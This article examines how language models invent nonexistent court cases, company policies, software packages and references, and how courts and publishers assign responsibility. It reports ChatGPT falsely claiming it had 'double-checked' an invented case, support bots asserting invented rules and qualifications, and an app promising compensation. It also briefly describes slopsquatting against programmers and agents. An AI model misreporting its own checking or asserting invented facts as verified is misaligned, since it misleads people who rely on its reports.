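# Plausible nonexistent artifacts: invented citations, company policies, software packages and references, and who acts on them

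## What an invented artifact is, and how one misled a court

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write things that are plausible but false, which is usually called hallucination. In one form of hallucination, the model invents a specific, named thing that looks real, such as a court decision, a refund rule, a software package, a journal article or a web address. Lawyers have cited invented decisions to judges, scientists have published bibliographies that list invented articles, and an airline's customer has bought tickets relying on a refund rule that the airline never had.

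An *invented artifact* is a specific, checkable thing that a model names but that does not exist. It differs from an ordinary false statement in how it can be shown to be false. For example, a chatbot might tell a passenger that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing it. If that is wrong, showing it takes legal argument. But if the chatbot also cites a decision in a format lawyers recognise, with two party names, a volume and page number, a court and a year, someone can look up whether the decision exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose to count references across 2.5 million scientific papers because a cited work either exists or doesn't.

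An *authoritative record* is the list or text that settles whether an artifact exists, such as the published reports of the courts, a bibliographic database or a company's own policy. Looking an artifact up there before using it is an *existence check*. The check is simple, but it can mistake a real package for an invented one, because programs can refer to a package by one name while the public store lists it under another. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested code-writing models for invented package names and later had to remove 26 names from a published count because the code had been correct.

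An existence check also misses references whose details are correct but whose text does not support the claim. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) gives these references a separate level. Catching them, or an invented holding in a real case, takes a *support check*, which means reading the source. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis plans to make a similar distinction by telling users whether a court is discussing an invented citation, an invented case name attached to another case's citation, or an invented quotation or holding in a real case.

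### How a model writes a citation to nothing

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, likens a language model to a far more advanced version of a phone's autocomplete. The model has learned from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by adding one likely piece after another. Legal citations suit this procedure because their form is so regular: a party name, "v.", another party name, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page, a court and a year. If the question is about air travel, the second party is likely to be an airline. Each piece can be a sensible continuation of the ones before it, but the procedure doesn't include checking a list of decided cases. When the training text mentions a real case often, the likely continuation tends to be the true one. The model can still produce a citation without that support, because a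 citation fits the sentence and training tends to reward a guess over a blank.

A reference can be right in some fields and wrong in others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models produce 108,000 references without a search tool and checked each one field by field. When asked for fifteen references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the nine, got the title right in about 40% of them, the year in about 41%, the authors in only 13%, and every field in 8%.

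Models can also meet the formal requirements of a citation much more easily than they can cite a real publication. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked models for references and then added a demand that all of them be from a set range of recent years. Only 0.1% of GPT-4o's references were dated outside that range, but the share that the checking software could match to a real publication fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. The models in both studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the pattern matters more here than the rates.

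Invented references often mix true and false details. Ansari sorted 100 of them, from papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025, by their most prominent fault. Of these, 66 were entirely made up, 27 mixed real details with false ones, and four carried the working identifier of an unrelated paper. A reader who clicked one of those four links would land on a genuine article and might not check further.

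Models invent package names in the same way. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers fetch by name, and many names briefly describe what the code does. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered a request with a mix of real and invented packages. The invented names fitted the task well enough that a programmer could mistake them for real ones.

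The ChatGPT that a New York lawyer used in early 2023 did not have *retrieval*, which many products now use to give the model search results or documents to answer from.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit. Steven Schwartz, who had practised law for about thirty years, always in state courts, did the research. He was not admitted to the federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers. Judge Castel later set out what followed in numbered findings in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

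The firm's research service gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from his family and the press, and assumed that it was "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it produced a general answer with no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up". In each of these requests, Schwartz took it for granted that such cases existed instead of asking whether they did.

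On March 1 LoDuca filed the result under penalty of perjury. He had read it for style but had read none of the cases, and Schwartz had seen only excerpts of them. Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full text of the leading case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before this filing or only before the next one.

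Avianca's lawyers replied on March 15 that they could not locate most of the cases, and they listed seven of the missing ones. LoDuca forwarded the reply without reading it. Schwartz read it and reasoned that a missing case might be unpublished or hard to access. Nobody withdrew the citations. The court ran its own search, could not find all the cases either, and on April 11 and 12 ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

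Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for six of the nine and received what looked like partial versions, according to his declaration to the court, much of which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*. He found two more on the firm's research service and could not find the last. On April 25 LoDuca signed and filed what Schwartz had gathered.

The six opinions looked real. *Varghese* names three real federal judges, although one sits on a different court of appeals, and its docket number and law-report citation belong to other cases. But reading it gave reason for doubt. A claim over one man's death turns without explanation into another man's complaint about losing his seat on an overbooked flight, and several of the decisions it cites do not exist either. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another of the six cites itself as precedent.

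Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that it was in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. In May, Schwartz offered screenshots of the exchange as proof that ChatGPT had assured him of its reliability, which suggested that he had asked before filing. In June, he said he had asked after May 4, when Castel ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be sanctioned. Both filings had been submitted by then. Castel counted the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

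In either version, ChatGPT's answer was no evidence that the case existed. ChatGPT wrote that it had confirmed the case "upon double-checking", but the programmer Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, objected that it could not double-check. "Yes, I double-checked" is a common reply to a question like that, so a language model is likely to generate it.

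On June 22 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge named on an invented opinion. The same day he dismissed the suit because it was filed too late. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he faulted the lawyers mainly for what they did after March 15. If they had owned up soon after Avianca's brief or his April orders, he wrote, the record "would look quite different".

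How much Schwartz knew is less clear. Willison, writing before the hearing, found it surprisingly hard to get ChatGPT to write out the full *Varghese* opinion without obvious warnings, and wondered whether the April filing was a deliberate cover-up. Castel found, more narrowly, that Schwartz had good reason to suspect that two of the cases did not exist and avoided finding out.

### Four stages

The affair had four stages. *Invention* is when the model produces the artifact. *Acceptance* is when someone believes the artifact is real. Schwartz accepted the model's output directly, and LoDuca accepted it because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years. *Action* is what the *downstream actor*, the person, organisation or program that relies on the output, does with it, which here was filing it in court. *Discovery* is when someone finds that the artifact does not exist.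 Avianca's lawyers found this out 14 days after the first filing, and the lawyers responsible for the filing admitted it after 85 days.

The stages can also repeat. The April orders should have ended the matter, but they led to a second round in which the court received six invented opinions. Until then it had received only citations and quotations.

Remedies act at different stages. A better model produces fewer invented artifacts. Looking up an artifact before acting on it can keep someone from relying on a fake. A fine comes after discovery, so it can prevent only later cases. Discovery in *Mata* owed a good deal to circumstance, since the other side had money at stake and lawyers with access to a full database. UNC Law Library points out that the reported cases are only those in which somebody got caught.

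### Three more cases and six questions

In the second case, the invented artifact was a company policy. In 2022 a support chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after buying his tickets. The airline's actual policy did not allow this, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. The airline was the *deployer*, the organisation that makes the system available to users.

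The third concerns software. A model writes code that calls for a package missing from the *package registry*, a public store such as PyPI or npm from which programs download software by name. Churilov found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions by five recent models were missing in this way. Normally the installation fails, but an attacker can register the missing name and wait for someone to install it, a practice called *slopsquatting*. The installer may be a programmer or an *agent*, a model that runs commands itself.

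The fourth kind is the scholarly reference. An author cites a nonexistent article that a model suggested, nobody looks it up, and the reference is published. From the 2.5 million papers they studied, Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were nearly 147,000 such references in four large collections in 2025.

Six questions put the cases on a common footing.

| | Court case | Company policy | Software package | Scholarly reference |
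|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the authoritative record? | Court reports and dockets | The company's own policy | The package registry | Journals and bibliographic databases |
| Who can add to it? | Courts | The company | Anyone with an email address | Publishers and database operators |
| Who acts? | A lawyer or litigant | A customer | A programmer or an agent | An author, then later readers |
| What does the action do? | Puts a claim before a judge | Commits money | Runs code | Adds a false source to the literature |
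| How soon does the error show? | When an opponent or the court looks | When the customer asks for the money | At once if the name is free; perhaps not at all if an attacker holds it | Often only if someone audits the list |
| Who pays? | The lawyer, but also the opponent and the court | The customer, unless a tribunal shifts the loss | Whoever runs the code | Readers who search for it or rely on it |

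Whether an invented artifact can become real depends on who can add to the record. Only a court can issue a decision, although legal databases can include an invented one by mistake. Castel attached *Varghese* to his order as a warning, with a watermark against citing it, and Westlaw and Lexis both at first loaded its full text, including links to the invented cases it cited. They removed it within days. A company could rewrite its policy to match the one its chatbot invented. On a package registry, a stranger can publish a package under the exact name a model invented, and a check that the package exists will then succeed. Web addresses have the same weakness, because someone else could register a *phantom domain*, which is an address that a model invented.

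The effects of acting on an invented artifact also vary more than the word "hallucination" suggests. A citation in a brief is an assertion, which an opponent can contest before a judge relies on it. A package name in code is, as Churilov puts it, "an installation request rather than a textual claim", and the request may go through with nobody to object.

The fine in *Mata* went into the court's registry. Avianca never asked to be reimbursed for its legal fees, so it bore the cost of finding out that the cases did not exist.

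## The view that whoever relies on a source must check it

In *Mata*, Judge Castel blamed the lawyers who filed the citations, and most judges since have reasoned the same way. On this view, anyone who relies on a source must check it first, and anyone who signs a document vouches for its sources, no matter what wrote them. In April 2026, Judge Kai Scott of the federal court in Philadelphia wrote that lawyers and people representing themselves must all verify their filings before submitting them, adding "Full stop." Scott was fining a lawyer for his second set of bad citations, at least one of them invented. The ruling appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026).

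### Why the signer

A judge cannot research every brief from scratch, so the court relies on the person who signed it to have done the research. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) wrote for Delaware's Court of Chancery that a lawyer's signature is "not a procedural formality; it is a certification to the tribunal."

The duty is also much older than language models. According to Scott, any first-semester law student would know to make sure that a cited authority supports the point, and the lawyer in that case had practised for nearly 40 years. Because the duty predates these programs, a court can enforce it without finding out whether a person or a program made up the citation.

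It also takes less work overall if the person who puts a citation into a document checks it. That person can look it up once, but if they don't, the opponent and the court each have to. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) describes how the judges of a federal appeals court tested a lawyer's excuse by going through the case summaries on free legal websites. The argument from effort is weaker when a fabricated quotation is attributed to a real decision, as most of the 16 that the court listed in *Fletcher* were. Catching those takes a support check, which is more work than one lookup but still modest for someone paid to do it.

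Finally, nobody can fine a chatbot or take away its licence, so if a lawyer could meet the duty by trusting software, no one would answer for the error. Will held that counsel cannot rely on a paralegal to meet it, "much less on an artificial intelligence program." The lawyer whom Scott fined said he had checked his citations with what he called an AI-assisted legal research tool, and argued unsuccessfully that Scott's standing order on AI had not specified human verification.

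### What lawyers must do, and what it costs them if they don't

In US federal trial courts the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Whoever presents a paper to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the paper's legal claims. Castel held that an invented decision isn't existing law. The signer need not have meant to deceive anyone. Scott asked only whether the lawyer should have known that the citations were wrong.

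The fines are mostly small compared with legal fees. Scott fined the same lawyer $2,500 the first time and $5,000 the second, with a warning that a third breach would go to the state's disciplinary board. At the upper end, Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Ohio held two lawyers in contempt in February 2026, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline.

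Lawyers' professional bodies have reached the same position based on the rules of conduct. In July 2024, the American Bar Association, the main national organisation of US lawyers, wrote in Formal Opinion 512 that how closely a lawyer must verify a model's output depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, however, the lawyer must review the citations and correct any errors. The opinion is advisory, but a lawyer who ignores it risks discipline under their state's conduct rules, with penalties ranging from a reprimand to loss of the licence to practise.

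Rule 11 does not govern appeals, so appeals courts have used other powers. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the result. Many commenters said lawyers already had to be accurate, and the court dropped the idea. In *Fletcher*, in February 2026, it used its existing powers to fine Heather Hersh $2,500 for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and for abusing the judicial process. Hersh had first blamed publicly available versions of the cases, and did not admit to using AI until the court asked directly. Elrod wrote that a franker answer would probably have earned Hersh a lighter penalty, and that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risk.

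Two other appeals courts sanctioned lawyers at about the same time. The Tenth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained seven cases that ChatGPT had made up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*. The Sixth Circuit applied the rule on frivolous appeals to two Tennessee lawyers who had submitted more than two dozen fake citations, which it called "misconduct in arguing the appeal", according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

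Florida has gone further and written the existence check into its court rules. The Supreme Court of Florida made the change in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Since June 15, 2026, everyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Sanctions include a reprimand, costs, striking the document, contempt and dismissal of the case. The rule doesn't mention AI, but the court adopted it to replace differing local orders on disclosing AI use, and forbade lower courts from imposing such requirements.

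The Florida rule is worded more strictly than Rule 11. Signers vouch only "to the best of" their knowledge that there are good grounds for the document, but the new clause on authorities has no such qualification. A signer who searched in good faith and still missed a fake has therefore made a false representation, although the court may choose not to punish it. The clause is less clear about a real decision that the filer cites by the correct name and page for something it does not hold.

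English courts have imposed much the same duty through their general supervision of lawyers. In a claim against the London borough of Haringey, Frederick Ayinde's lawyers cited five decisions that did not exist. At the time, nobody had offered an accepted explanation of where they came from (Regan, 2025, *The insider*), but the judge still ordered Ayinde's barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the costs they had wasted. Another judge then referred the matter, together with a claim against Qatar National Bank, to Dame Victoria Sharp, president of the King's Bench Division (Sharp, 2025, *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank*). In the bank case, the client had done the legal research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist.

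Sharp and a second judge decided both cases in June 2025, in the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). Lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, and so must lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. If they don't, the court can respond with a public admonition, a costs order, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The hearing had focused on whether to begin contempt proceedings, according to *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025) by Kingsley Napley, the law centre's solicitors. The court decided not to begin them and referred the lawyers to their regulators.

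### What authors must do

Scholarly publishing has a similar duty but much weaker enforcement. Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules require every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Authors must therefore make sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy of any part. Under the same rules, a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be accountable, and the human authors are responsible for whatever it contributed. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, also rules out AI authors.

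The usual penalty is a correction or a retraction. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, gives the example of a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. Most authors face neither penalty. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit that found invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Publishers had not responded to 98.4% of them by the time of the audit.

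arXiv, the site where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, took a harder line in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalties on X. Each author of a paper is responsible for all of it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated", as FlowingData (2026) quotes him. If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output, they lose the right to post for a year. 404 Media lists his examples, which include invented references and leftover remarks by the chatbot, such as an offer to make further changes. Dietterich's reasoning was that if the authors left in something so easy to catch, readers can't trust the rest of the paper either.

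Dietterich wrote that after the one-year suspension, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later told CERN Courier (2026) that only some authors will have to meet this condition, depending on why they were suspended, and typically for three papers. Even so, a year without access to their field's main channel may hurt a young researcher more than a $2,500 fine hurts an established lawyer.

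The main criticism of the ban is in the headline of a Times Higher Education article, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through readers' complaints, and Sigurðsson conceded that such tools take a lot of work to test and soon go out of date. The high standard of proof makes wrongful bans less likely, but it also means the penalty falls on authors careless enough to leave obvious traces.

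### Who in a chain has to check

Many documents have several signers, who often did not do the research themselves. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached the rules of professional conduct over a brief containing authorities that AI had invented, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the court through whom lawyers from elsewhere file their papers. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

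So local counsel breached the duty but was spared the penalty. A brief's late arrival should not cancel the duty, because out-of-state lawyers could then send every brief an hour before the deadline and no one the court knows would ever have to check it. Scott also gave little weight to time pressure, since the lawyer could have asked for an extension. The argument for leniency is that local counsel did not write the brief and did not make excuses for it. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, another case in the same Delaware court, Choe-Groves imposed no sanction on a lawyer who had quickly reported his own AI errors.

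A Philadelphia judge had divided the consequences similarly in January. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc*, Kearney (2026) pointed out that members of that court's bar swear to ensure that out-of-town colleagues follow its rules, and he found both the drafting lawyer and the local one in breach. The drafting lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal-services charity, and the local lawyer had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to others, Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports. Judges sometimes punish secondary signers more severely. A federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 for signing papers with fake citations, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

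Richard Rollo, who signed the brief in *Leiske*, chaired the AI subcommittee at his large firm. He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal there, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. When the other side exposed the invented quotations, Rollo's side filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court's rules make a firm jointly responsible for its partners' breaches except in exceptional circumstances. The court fined Rollo $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

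A signer can therefore delegate the checking but remains responsible if nobody does it properly. It is less settled how much of the checking the last person in the chain must repeat. Local counsel with an hour could probably look up every case in a brief by name, but could not read them all.

arXiv normally holds all co-authors of a paper jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. But it would not suspend the thousands of authors on a paper from a large physics experiment. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv would let the collaboration identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and impose the main sanction.

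### People who cannot easily check

This view suits professionals, who have training, databases and repeated warnings. Many people who act on invented artifacts have none of these. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, agrees that "the buck stops with the attorney", but adds that even lawyers can find the duty hard to meet when they work alone or in small firms, with heavy caseloads and little support. People without a lawyer are even less able to meet it, and they account for about 60% of the US cases that UNC Law Library describes. Pfefferkorn writes that most people cannot afford a lawyer, so it is no wonder that they turn to free or cheap AI tools.

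They also have less reason to be suspicious. When Elrod refused to accept ignorance as an excuse, she pointed to years of news stories, training courses, scholarly articles and warnings from judges, much of which is meant for lawyers. Anyone can search the free databases, but a failed search is hard to interpret, and even Schwartz, an experienced lawyer, misread one in *Mata*.

A client with a lawyer may have even less chance to catch the error. In *Ader*, a court ordered both the defendants and their lawyer to compensate the plaintiff for the delay caused by false citations, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

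Defenders of the duty can reply that an invented case wastes just as much of an opponent's time when the person citing it has no lawyer. Rule 11 and the Florida rule both bind such people, and a federal court in Mississippi made one of them pay Amazon's costs of responding to fabricated citations. The standard can still vary with the person, because Rule 11 requires only an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances. Will (2025), in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, treated fake citations as improper even from a man representing himself, while accepting that such litigants get some latitude. The court denied his motion and ordered him to provide a certification about his use of generative AI, a much milder response than holding him in contempt.

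Expecting users to check sources does not have to excuse the seller. Pfefferkorn wants lawyers to check their work and companies to stop overselling their legal AI tools. In many of the cases she studied, the lawyer had not understood that the tool could be wrong.

These replies work for people who present an invented artifact to someone else. They are much weaker for a person who asks a chatbot for a reading list and wastes an afternoon looking for the books, and weaker still for Jake Moffatt, the Air Canada customer. Moffatt did not sign or vouch for anything, and the airline held the authoritative record.

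## The view that a company must answer for what its chatbot invents

Jake Moffatt took about as much care as a customer can by asking the airline what its rule was before he bought his tickets. He asked through the chatbot on its website. Several courts and many commentators think that in such a case the company that deployed the chatbot should bear the cost of a wrong answer. The company chose the chatbot and benefits from using it. It also knows its own rules, which customers can learn only from the company.

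### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day he looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Christopher Rivers quotes the answer from a screenshot in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to the chatbot, customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

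Moffatt paid $794.98 (Canadian) to fly out and $845.38 to fly back. An employee had told him by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. He applied for the refund on November 17 and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link.

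The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt represented himself and did not name a legal ground, so Rivers treated his claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly told him something untrue or misleading, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result.

Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling a service to a consumer, and its own web page showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong. In response to the claim of carelessness, the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable for the same reason.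 He also accepted that Moffatt would not have knowingly paid full price for a last-minute flight.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took the airline to be saying that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot is part of Air Canada's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on it. The airline pointed to its contract terms as well, but never filed them.

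Rivers awarded $650.88 of the $880 Moffatt claimed, because a passenger on a reduced fare still pays taxes and airport charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The claim was for misrepresentation, not breach of a promise, but $650.88 is what Moffatt would have received if Air Canada had honoured the chatbot's answer.

The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that it contains so little about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Sookman thinks the airline might have defended itself by describing how the chatbot was trained and tested. Air Canada also does not seem to have relied on a disclaimer. Sookman later added that, according to an article published by the Canadian Bar Association, the company had not used AI to build the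 chatbot. If so, the best-known ruling on an invented policy did not involve an AI hallucination.

The law on programmed machines would then have been enough to decide it. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), which Sookman cites, a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, reasoning that a computer does only what its human programmers direct. That reasoning fits a language model less well, because no one at a company directs a model to make up a refund rule.

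### Specialist titles that don't exist

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, gave a reason that does fit language models. Aesthetify, a company offering beauty treatments, had an AI chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. Its managing directors are two doctors with a large following, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot answered three questions about their qualifications by calling them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, in aesthetic medicine and in aesthetic treatments, and it offered an appointment each time. Neither man has any specialist qualification, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany. These facts come from the court's judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued.

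Aesthetify argued that nobody had decided on these answers. It said that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only text from the clinic's website, which never described the two as specialists, and that the system produced its replies autonomously from statistical calculations. Even assuming all this, the court found that the company itself had misled the public, because it had chosen to run the chatbot and could limit what it wrote. After the association complained, the company had the chatbot set to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist and added a filter to block the word in replies, and the false answers stopped. The court also cited a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the output of a contract-writing program as its operator's own conduct.

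A filter added after a complaint shows that a company can suppress a falsehood it knows about, not that it could have anticipated it. The judges addressed this in an alternative line of reasoning. They said people considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the clinic should have made sure before launch that the chatbot answered that question correctly. This limit seems sensible because a deployer must get only the predictable questions right, which is possible, rather than every question a visitor might think of.

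Aesthetify also said that the public knows chatbots make mistakes and would check their answers. The court knew of no evidence for this. It thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. It also thought that a company whose customers distrusted chatbots would not have installed one. The second point is less convincing, since a company might install a chatbot because it is cheaper than staff.

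The court forbade the three descriptions, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and awarded the association €260 for its warning letter. The association did not need a patient to come forward, because German unfair competition law lets a registered consumer group stop a misleading statement if it could affect a purchase, whether or not anyone has lost money. The ruling was not final when CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) summarised it in July, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

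On June 9, 2026, a lower court in Munich applied similar reasoning to Google, whose search engine shows AI-written summaries above its results. Some of these summaries had linked two publishers to scams, but none of the cited sources supported the connection. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), the court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements" and rejected the argument that users could check the sources themselves.

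### Why the deployer should pay

Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the Munich ruling in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, calling it "the accountability we need". They argue that Google would be liable for mistakes in the summaries if it had hired people to write them, so it should not escape liability by using a program instead.

In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that if the customer bears the loss, a company has an incentive to save on staff, buy a poor system and let other people pay for its errors. Hinojosa adds that the business decides whether to use a chatbot, sets its procedures and monitors it, while customers cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one when they rely on it. Webber and Newkirk (2026), in *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers*, also stress that AI errors are often hard to detect without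 independent verification.

An invented company policy is unusually hard to check. A lawyer who doubts a case can look it up in a database that the chatbot's maker does not control, but a customer who doubts a company's policy has to ask the company, and may reach the same chatbot.

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program that helps people write code, were being logged out whenever they switched devices. One of them wrote to customer support and got a reply, signed "Sam", that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek. Sam was a bot, and it had invented the rule. The user had no other place to check whether such a rule existed.

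The news spread on Reddit and Hacker News, discussion sites popular with programmers. Fortune described reports of users cancelling their subscriptions and complaints that the company had not been open about who was answering. A co-founder, Michael Truell, then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy". CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* also describes a wave of cancellations at Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

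So the company suffered for its mistake without any court being involved. Cursor's customers were unusually well placed to respond, because they compared notes in public and could easily leave, so their case doesn't show that the market can deal with invented policies in general. Moffatt, by contrast, had already flown, and his loss was too small to justify hiring a lawyer, as most losses of this kind probably are. CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) reports that the China Consumers Association listed unreliable information among the common complaints about AI customer service in the first half of 2026. Few of those complaints are likely to end in a judgment. A lawsuit by a consumer association, as in Hamm, is a partial remedy, since it stops the statement but doesn't compensate anyone who believed it.

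Critics usually object that liability will scare companies away from a useful technology or make them spend too much on compliance. Hinojosa replies that companies already answer for junior employees and automated checkouts, and that an innovation that works only by shifting its costs to consumers does not deserve a subsidy. This reply is persuasive when an airline's chatbot answers questions about the airline's fares, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that will discuss anything.

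### The promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court ruled for the developer in a case about a general-purpose AI app. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked the app about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, the app replied that the campus did exist and added, in City News Service's translation, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". After he pasted in the university's admissions information, the app replied that it had been wrong and suggested a lawsuit in the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he then sued for 9,999 yuan.

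The court announced its decision on December 29, 2025, and the press reported it widely in January. The court had not released the full judgment by February, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), so this account relies on summaries. The most detailed is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* by Song and Wu (2026), two journalists at the newspaper of China's courts.

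Liang argued first that the developer owed him what the app had promised. The court rejected this for four reasons. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise or act as someone else's messenger or representative. The developer had not used the model to communicate any intention of its own. Neither ordinary business practice nor public understanding made it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise. And the developer had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model wrote.

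His second argument was that the false information had wronged him. The court decided that the developer was liable only for careless errors, rather than for any harmful error, as the manufacturer of a defective product can be. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose to test its quality against, that its wrong answers are not normally dangerous, and that its provider cannot foresee or control everything it writes. The court also worried that stricter liability would hold back the industry.

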